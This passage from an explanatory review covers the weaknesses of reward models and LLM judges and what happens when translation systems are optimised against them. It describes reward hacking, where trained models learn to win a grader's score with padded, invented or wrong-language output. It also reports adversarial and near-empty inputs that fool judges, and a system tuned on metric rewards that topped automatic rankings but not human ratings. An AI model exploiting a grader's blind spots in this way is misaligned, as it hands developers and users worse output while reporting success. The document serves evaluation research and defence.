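Most of the new pairs were too easy, so Liu and colleagues ran an ordinary reward model on half of them and kept only those where its estimated probability was off by at least 0.2. For example, they dropped a pair if the model already preferred the on-topic answer with 90% confidence. They ended up with 2.4 million examples, about 70% of them synthetic, whereas a synthetic share of 1% or less was enough for MetricX-24. Their robust reward model (RRM) reads both answers at once and outputs a preference instead of two scores, but the same argument about prompts applies.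 *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by other researchers, also reports that this kind of borrowing was effective.

*OffsetBias* (Park, Jwa and colleagues, 2024) used far fewer but harder examples. Its off-topic method follows LLMBar, where the bad answer is a polished reply to a similar prompt. GPT-4 wrote both the similar prompt and the reply, and the good answer came from a weaker model or an existing dataset.

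In Park and colleagues' second method, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a hidden flaw, such as a wrong fact, a missing part or irrelevant additions. GPT-4 then checked that the answer was wrong. They had first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular appealing feature, but asking for a particular error worked better.

They also discarded every pair that two existing judges both got right. Together the checks removed about 60% of the pairs, leaving 3,062 off-topic and 5,442 flawed answers. These made up about 3% of the training data, and the other 268,000 examples came from existing preference datasets.

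Labelling flawed answers becomes a problem again if a grader has to give partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes test data in which a language model rewrites a real answer to show a named failure, then scores the result 0, 0.5 or 1 on each checklist item. An answer that lacks one item can therefore keep its credit for the rest, unlike the shortened translations that Google gave the worst possible score in 2023. But because the same model damages the answer and scores it, the labels can contain that model's mistakes.

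A reward model can take the prompt into account and still miss which style of answer it calls for. *RMGAP* (2026) takes four answers in different styles and writes a prompt to suit each one, such as a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery or for an explanation to teenagers. Three reward models from the Skywork family averaged between 64.7% and 70.0%. Training on bad answers borrowed at random from other prompts would hardly help here, since all four answers are on topic.

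### Nearly empty answers labelled as wrong

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported a much cruder failure, in which many judges accepted answers that contained almost nothing and did not answer the question. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate correct or incorrect. Across ten near-empty answers and five sets of questions, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% and Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6%.

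Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 questions from an existing set of 160,000 graded answers and had GPT-4o mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labelled it as wrong. They also made sure none of the ten test inputs was among these sentences. Then they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples and called the result Master-RM. The table compares it with the same model before training and with an earlier judge that other researchers had trained on the original 160,000. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

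| Judge | Nearly empty answers accepted, average | Worst case | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Trained on 160,000 graded answers | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM, with 20,000 fragments added | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary training, as with MetricX-24 on duplicated text. Training on the fragments removed about nine tenths of the remaining failures. The fragments were whole sentences, but training on them also removed some failures on inputs without any words. These inputs are still new examples of the same failure, because none of them contains an answer. A larger, 32-billion-parameter version of Master-RM did slightly worse, with a failure rate of 0.8% on average and 5.4% in the worst case.

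A fixed set of tests can also miss inputs that an attacker would find. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such graders, cites a search through judges' own likely outputs that found inputs they wrongly accepted more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The review calls this an upper bound because more realistic additions worked much less often. It also cites evidence that, in up to 77.9% of cases, simple patterns can fool even judges trained to check answers.

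### Gains on kinds of damage left out of training

Park and colleagues retrained their judge, leaving out one kind of bad answer each time. The table shows each version's accuracy on LLMBar, a set about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness (HHH), and human preferences between chatbots' answers (MT-Bench).

| Added bad answers | LLMBar | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic and flawed | 81.4% | 88.7% | 80.5% |
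| Flawed only | 67.2% | 88.5% | 80.1% |
| Off-topic only | 77.6% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The off-topic answers added 14 points on LLMBar, which includes pairs made by the same method, and almost nothing on the other two tests. The flawed answers added 3 to 5 points on all three. The set of flawed answers was nearly twice as large, but its wider range of errors seems the more likely reason for the broader gain.

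Park and colleagues also wrote 80 pairs by hand to test six weaknesses, some of which the training examples did not target. In 13 of the pairs, the user asks for a summary of a text but forgets to include it. The good answer asks for the text, and the bad one summarises an imaginary text. The Llama model they started from chose correctly on 61.5% of these pairs. Training it as a judge on ordinary preference data alone lowered its accuracy to 34.6%, and adding the constructed bad answers raised it to 92.3%. But when the researchers used the same bad answers to train a reward model, its score went from 7 correct out of 13 to 6.

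On another weakness the training data didn't target, a preference for familiar facts over what the user asked, the reward model fell from 11 correct out of 12 to 7, while the judge, trained on the same data, improved slightly. These results are hard to compare because the test sets are tiny and the researchers made the reward model by merging a newly trained model with an older one.

GPT-4 wrote 88% of the bad answers, while the good ones came from a variety of models. A grader could therefore gain accuracy by learning to penalize GPT-4's style, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the improvement. Borrowed answers avoid the problem because each one appears as both a good answer and a bad one.

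Changes that should make no difference give better evidence of transfer. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) alters RewardBench, a standard benchmark of prompts with one better and one worse answer. Its 28 kinds of alteration, such as typos, paraphrases and renamed variables in code, should leave the better answer better. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the right answers always use one format for the final result and the wrong answers another. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

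Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tested whether training on bad answers helps with these alterations. Their method, Crome, uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite an answer so that only one of them gets worse or better. They also pair two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie, and they keep only pairs that are hard for an ordinary reward model. None of the models in the table had been trained on the alterations used to test them.

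| Training data | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original preference pairs only | 80.6% | 60.0% |
| With borrowed answers (RRM) | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| With answers changed in one quality (Crome) | 85.2% | 67.9% |

Both methods gained more on the altered pairs than on the originals, as one would expect if they had weakened the models' reliance on surface features. Srivastava and colleagues had to rebuild reWordBench because its creators had not released it, and the table covers only one base model, Gemma-2-9B. More importantly, the results show that the gains transfer to new harmless changes, but not that they transfer to new kinds of error. A grader whose scores stay stable when someone adds typos may still overlook a missing fact.

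Accuracy on ordinary pairs is a poor predictor of this steadiness. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, added appealing but irrelevant features, such as confident wording or invented citations, to worse answers. They also opened better answers with a statement of the writer's race or gender. In both tests, they counted how often a correct verdict became wrong. Two reward models had about 83% accuracy on the original pairs, but 11.4% of correct verdicts became wrong for one and 23.3% for the other. The better model changed 288 verdicts from right to wrong and 243 from wrong to right, so instability rather than a consistent bias accounts for much of its 11.4%.

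Zhou and colleagues criticise OffsetBias for using general errors instead of targeting specific biases. They train graders on rejected answers with features that those biases favour, and report less bias with little loss of general ability. They use the same list of 12 biases for training and testing, which leaves open whether their method would reduce other biases. *FairJudge* (2026) includes similar contrasts in its 16,000 training examples.

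### What got worse

The table gives the accuracy of five reward models on RewardBench before and after each repair. Chat Hard contains conversations with subtler differences, and most of its pairs come from LLMBar. Scores are comparable only within a row, because training data and averaging methods differ between rows.

| Added to training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
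| Borrowed answers, Liu and colleagues | 97.8 → 96.5 | 51.5 → 65.6 | 78.5 → 83.9 | 94.6 → 90.6 |
| Borrowed answers, Srivastava and colleagues | 98.2 → 96.9 | 63.4 → 72.0 | 76.1 → 73.8 | 84.8 → 87.4 |
| One quality changed, Srivastava and colleagues | 98.2 → 97.2 | 63.4 → 68.8 | 76.1 → 83.5 | 84.8 → 91.1 |
| Off-topic and flawed answers, Park and colleagues | 99.4 → 97.2 | 65.1 → 80.7 | 87.8 → 89.0 | 86.4 → 90.6 |
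| Paraphrases of good and bad answers, Wu and colleagues | 93.6 → 90.5 | 70.6 → 66.4 | 84.6 → 78.9 | 86.6 → 84.9 |

Every repair that used bad answers raised accuracy on Chat Hard, where many wrong answers are polished but beside the point. All five repairs lowered accuracy on Chat by 1 to 3 points. The other side effects are hard to predict. Borrowed answers raised Safety scores and lowered Reasoning scores in the first row, but did the reverse in the second.

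The last row is different because Wu and colleagues added no bad answers. They paraphrased each training answer $y$ as $\tilde{y}$ and penalised the model for scoring the two differently:

$$\bigl(r(x,y)-s\bigr)^2+\alpha\bigl(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y})\bigr)^2,$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $s$ the human score and $\alpha$ the weight of the penalty, which they set to 10. This made the model steadier under the other alterations too. On Chat Hard, they report that its loss of accuracy on altered pairs fell by about half, from 16.6 to 8.7 points.

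However, more than half of that improvement comes from a 4.2-point fall in accuracy on the original pairs. Accuracy on the altered pairs rose by 3.6 points, from 54.1% to 57.7%. On Safety, accuracy fell on both sets, so the smaller gap between them is not an improvement. Wu and colleagues argue that scores on the original benchmark partly reflect overfitting. That is plausible for shortcuts like the maths formats, but it cannot explain why accuracy on the altered Safety pairs also fell. They suggest that the training data lacked safety examples.

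Another possible drawback is a grader that rejects too many correct answers. In *Checking the Checkers*, the mathematics reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of synthetically corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Master-RM does not seem to have this problem. Its accuracy was 94.5% on one set of human-checked verdicts and 84.4% on a harder one, compared with 95.0% and 82.5% for the judge trained without the fragments.

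*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that a dramatic judge bias was an artefact of a broken pipeline for making test answers. The same kind of fault would do more harm in training data, because the grader would learn from it.

Developers can collect real failures instead of constructing them, but they still need hard examples. *OSReward* (2026) presents a grader for agents that operate computers. The developers trained the grader on about 97,000 examples, deliberately including many failed runs. After the first stage of training, its main remaining error was accepting runs that only appeared to have succeeded. The developers added a second stage to train it on these cases, choosing ones that it got right on some attempts.

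## 2022 to 2026: what happens when systems are optimised for the grader's score

A grader that overrates one bad translation in 200 does little harm if people only use it to measure average quality. It does much more harm when a developer uses the score to choose which translation to output, or to train the translation model. Both uses favour translations with high scores, including those the grader overrates.

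Suppose that one in 200 of a system's translations is bad, but the grader scores it above every good translation. If the system translates a sentence $n$ times, the chance of at least one such translation is $1-0.995^n$.

| Candidates per sentence | Chance of at least one bad, overrated candidate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 16 | 7.7% |
| 256 | 72.3% |

Selecting by score outputs the bad translation in all of these cases. Choosing a candidate at random would output a bad translation 0.5% of the time, however many candidates there were.

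The formula assumes that every sentence is equally risky, which is too pessimistic for large $n$. If all the bad candidates came from a tenth of the sentences and made up 5% of the attempts at those sentences, selection would output a bad candidate for 5.6% of all sentences with 16 candidates each, and for 10% with 256. The 10% figure is still 20 times the original rate of one in 200. That original rate is realistic for some failures, though graders won't overrate all of them. *Hy-MT3* reports off-target output, usually text in the wrong language, in 0.24% to 2.81% of samples in a human evaluation of game translations from six models.

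Training on the selected translations can make the problem worse. With eight candidates per sentence, 3.9% of the selected translations would be bad. If the model learned to produce bad translations at the same rate as they appeared in its training data, that share would rise to 27% in the next round and 92% in the one after. In practice, each round of training moves the model only part of the way toward that rate, so the errors can stay rare for a while before they spread.

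### A reward that rose while translations got worse

*Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used reference-free metrics as reward models for training translation systems. For each source sentence, the system wrote eight candidates and was then trained on the one the metric scored highest. This process ran for 10 or 20 rounds. One of the metrics was COMET-QE, which in DEMETR had barely distinguished translations from unrelated sentences.

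The reward kept rising, but in three of the four main settings scores from BLEURT, which compares translations with references, fell at some point during training. This pattern is called overoptimisation. He and colleagues read the outputs and found that many were far too long or too short, or in the wrong language. In one Chinese–English example, COMET-QE gave 2.84 to a correct heading about the rule of drinking Red Label whisky. It gave 5.60 to the same heading followed by five invented pieces of advice, such as never to drink alone, and 4.58 to a mostly German version.

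These errors were rare in the early and middle rounds and could then surge, much as the compounding arithmetic suggests.

To fix this, a program compared every candidate's length with the source's and identified its language. Any candidate that failed either check could not win. The table shows average BLEURT scores on the test sets with the version of COMET-QE trained on DA ratings. Llama 2 is a general language model, and NLLB is a translation model that covers 200 languages.

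| Model and languages | Before | Reward only | Reward with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, high-resource | 67.6 | 69.7 | 70.3 |
| Llama 2, low-resource | 58.6 | 69.6 | 69.5 |
| NLLB, high-resource | 61.2 | 61.7 | 63.1 |
| NLLB, low-resource | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

The checks turned a loss of 18 points into a gain of 6.5 in the worst setting and did almost no harm where training already worked. A developer who compared the two versions by reward would have chosen the worse one, because with the checks the reward rose much more slowly, and in one setting it fell while BLEURT rose.

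COMET would not have revealed the problem either, even though it uses a reference. In the worst setting, its score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 while BLEURT's collapsed. He et al. suspect that COMET and COMET-QE are too similar and miss the same wrong-language output.

Professional translators also compared Llama 2's translations before and after training with the checks. They judged the later translation better or equally good in 92.5% of English–Chinese cases and 87.3% of Chinese–English ones. The test had no version trained without the checks, so it supports the method as a whole but doesn't show how much the checks contributed.

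### Choosing among 128 translations

Choosing translations by metric score can go wrong even when no model is trained on the metric. In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro translate each source 128 times, then used various metrics to choose one translation. They used reference-based metrics to compare each candidate with all the others, as Amrhein and Sennrich had done with COMET, and reference-free metrics to score each candidate against the source. The baseline was greedy decoding, which produces a single translation by taking the most probable next word at every step.

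Many researchers had assumed that evaluation is safe if one metric selects the translations and a different one scores them. The table shows a test of this assumption for MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX-23, with scores averaged over 14 language pairs.

| Grader used to measure | Greedy | Chosen by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX-23 (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
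| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi-23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

XCOMET and CometKiwi, which come from different developers than MetricX, both gave the chosen translations higher scores than the greedy ones. But human raters, who marked errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs, judged the chosen translations worse overall. Kovacs and colleagues tested eight metrics this way. None gave a general improvement over greedy decoding, and some made translations significantly worse for particular language pairs.

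COMET-22, BLEURT and chrF fell, so a developer who looked at all seven rows would have had a warning. But a drop in chrF is an unreliable warning, since it occurred with every neural metric that Kovacs and colleagues used to choose translations, probably because those metrics accept wording that differs from the reference.

Selecting translations by a single metric's score usually lowered accuracy, though it tended to improve fluency in high-resource languages. Using MetricX-23 to choose English translations of Chinese user reviews reduced the average penalty for fluency errors from 0.51 to 0.22 but raised the penalty for accuracy errors from 1.23 to 2.36. On English–German reviews, however, the accuracy penalty fell from 2.32 to 0.89.

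In one of the Chinese texts, a customer asks whether an order has shipped, and the seller answers that it hasn't but can go out in the afternoon. MetricX-23 and XCOMET both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. When used for this kind of selection, MetricX-23 compares each candidate with the other candidates and not with the source, so a mistake that many candidates share raises a candidate's score.

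In earlier human evaluations, selection by one metric had helped. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency, and that Gemini's ordinary output was already so fluent that the loss of accuracy outweighed any further gain in fluency. They did not test this directly.

Combining metrics worked better. The best method ranked the 128 candidates separately with several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank. Human raters scored its choices significantly better than greedy translations. To be chosen, an overrated candidate has to rank well on most of the metrics, which is less likely if the metrics miss different errors. For example, CometKiwi and COMET-22 gave the out-of-stock translation low scores.

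### WMT25: first in the automatic ranking, lower with human raters

In August 2025, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues published an automatic ranking, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, and warned that it could favour systems that use a metric to choose among candidate translations. For most language pairs, the ranking averaged scores from five graders: XCOMET, MetricX-24, CometKiwi, and two language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, using the GEMBA-ESA prompt. The organisers included the language models partly to counter systems tuned towards learned metrics, but some teams had used GEMBA itself as a reward.

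Human ratings followed in November. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter model, ranked first in the automatic evaluation in 15 of 16 language pairs. Its developers had trained it with rewards from XCOMET and from GEMBA using DeepSeek-V3. Human raters placed it level with the best entry in only two pairs, English–Italian and English–Korean.

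The table shows some of the language pairs in which it ranked first in the automatic evaluation. The ranks from human evaluation are ranges because some systems are too close to separate, and they include the human translation as an entry.

| Language pair | Human rank | Human score | Best machine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| English–Russian | 2 | 80.2 | 83.4 |
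| English–Estonian | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

Tuning probably explains much of the gap, and the organisers saw similar drops for other systems that used metrics in training or selection. But nobody has compared Shy-hunyuan-MT with a version trained without these rewards. It was the best system in 10 language pairs among systems limited to public data and at most 20 billion parameters, so the training may well have improved its translations, but by less than the scores implied.

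For Egyptian Arabic, however, many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, instead of the dialect. Human raters gave each of the top four systems in the automatic ranking less than 4 out of 100. They gave similarly low scores to some general-purpose models that were probably never tuned on these metrics, so tuning cannot be the whole cause, though a reward that ignores dialect does nothing to correct the error.

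All three learned metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1, the machine system that people rated best. Both judges scored GPT-4.1 higher, perhaps because their prompt names the target language, but the gap was only 2 points for Command A and 9 for GPT-4.1, which was judging its own output. The gap in the human scores was 74 points. Both judges still gave Shy-hunyuan-MT about 75 out of 100.

### Two translation systems from 2026

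*UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes a University of Amsterdam system that relies entirely on selection. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each translate a text eight times, with each attempt meant to improve on the last. Gemini 3.5 Flash then judges every pair of translations from the same model, and also compares each model's winner with the other model's candidates.

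The team tested possible graders on human ratings from WMT25, using random sets of eight translations per source. The table shows how often each grader's first choice was also the raters' favourite. A random choice would match the raters' favourite about 12.5% of the time.

| Grader | English–Chinese | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (judge) | 20.2% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 (judge) | 19.7% | 36.0% |
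| MetricX-24-XXL | 18.2% | 17.5% |

For Russian, the judge is clearly better. For Chinese, it leads MetricX-24 by four texts out of 198, but it ranked all eight much better, with a rank correlation of 0.224 against 0.023. The tuned systems in the WMT25 data may again have made learned metrics look worse than they are.

The team's main safeguard counters position bias by running every comparison in both orders, because Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its verdict in 10% to 14% of pairs when the order changed. The paper mentions no rule-based check for length, language or repetition. The team's prompt tells the judge to ignore length, which may stop it from favouring long translations but could also make it more likely to overlook missing or repeated text.

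The judge is also one of the two translators, so it may favour its own model family's style. The improvement that led the team to choose its sampling method is somewhat suspect too, because the experiment used CometKiwi to select translations and COMET and MetricX-24 to measure the gain. Kovacs and colleagues had shown that scores from related metrics can rise in this situation when people see no improvement.

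Tencent's developers built Hy-MT3 using TransRubric, a judge that lists a translation's errors and then scores it from 0 to 100. They wanted it to measure progress and guide development. Even when a grader isn't used as a training reward, developers who keep whichever version scores best are selecting for its score.

As a precaution, each TransRubric score averages the scores of two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.5, and a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, rescores the general benchmarks with GEMBA. Both graders put the largest Hy-MT3 model narrowly ahead of Qwen3.8-Max, its closest rival that doesn't reason first, by 88.5 to 88.0 and by 81.9 to 81.1.

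The second grader, GEMBA, is most useful for checking DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which is both a competitor and half of TransRubric. When DeepSeek reasons before translating, TransRubric ranks it first of all the models with 94.1, about two points ahead of the next, while GEMBA ranks it fourth. A judge's preference for its own translations could explain the difference, but without reasoning DeepSeek ranks only fifth among its peers on TransRubric, so the evidence is mixed.

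Tencent also compared TransRubric with ten annotators. TransRubric's scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points between runs, compared with 15.6 for the annotators' scores. This stability helps to measure small improvements, but it doesn't protect against optimisation. A translation model can learn to exploit a mistake that the judge makes every time, though not random variation in the score.

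For game translation, the developers had people count off-target output, broken placeholders, broken formatting tags and wrong terms. Hy-MT3 had the lowest rate of each error, tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on broken placeholders.

### How much the defences catch

Rule-based checks take little compute, and fluency does not help a text pass them. Results from He and colleagues are the best evidence for using them, but rules catch only the errors their designers thought of. An invented clause of plausible length in the right language passes both of the checks He and colleagues used.

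Length limits also catch some repetition, such as a translation written out twice, but they miss a translation that repeats its first half in place of its second, because its length is normal. Catching that requires a separate count of repeated phrases, which should allow for repetition in the source, such as a song's chorus.

Automatic language identification can confuse closely related languages. The WMT25 organisers ran an identifier on all the translations, and it labelled many Serbian texts in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian. When they converted the same texts to Cyrillic, it labelled them as Serbian. A training run that rejected every flagged candidate would have discarded good translations. Detecting the wrong script is easier, because a few lines of code can count the letters. That check would have caught the University of Amsterdam's 2025 system, which wrote 96% of its words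 in Latin script when the task called for Serbian Cyrillic.

Using a different grader for the final test helps only if it doesn't share the first grader's gaps. In He and colleagues' experiment, BLEURT detected the failure that COMET missed, but XCOMET and CometKiwi favourably rated the poor outputs that MetricX-QE selected. Most learned metrics are trained on the same WMT ratings, so they can share gaps. Switching to a different type of grader is safer than switching to another metric of the same type, and disagreement between types is a good reason to read the outputs. Retraining the grader on known failures, as with Master-RM, makes those failures harder to exploit but doesn't address unknown ones.

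**Human evaluation of samples** is the only one of these defences that can reveal an error nobody anticipated, and WMT still uses human raters to evaluate translation systems in 2026. But raters also make errors. In the Serbian evaluation, they scored texts in the wrong script anywhere from 10 to 90, and a researcher who re-annotated 40 documents concluded that the official scores had probably overrated two systems.

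The sample also has to come from the optimised system's output. In the example with one bad translation in 200, a reader needs to check about 600 ordinary translations for a 95% chance of seeing a bad one. After selection from 16 candidates, 38 are enough, because selection has made the failure 15 times as common.
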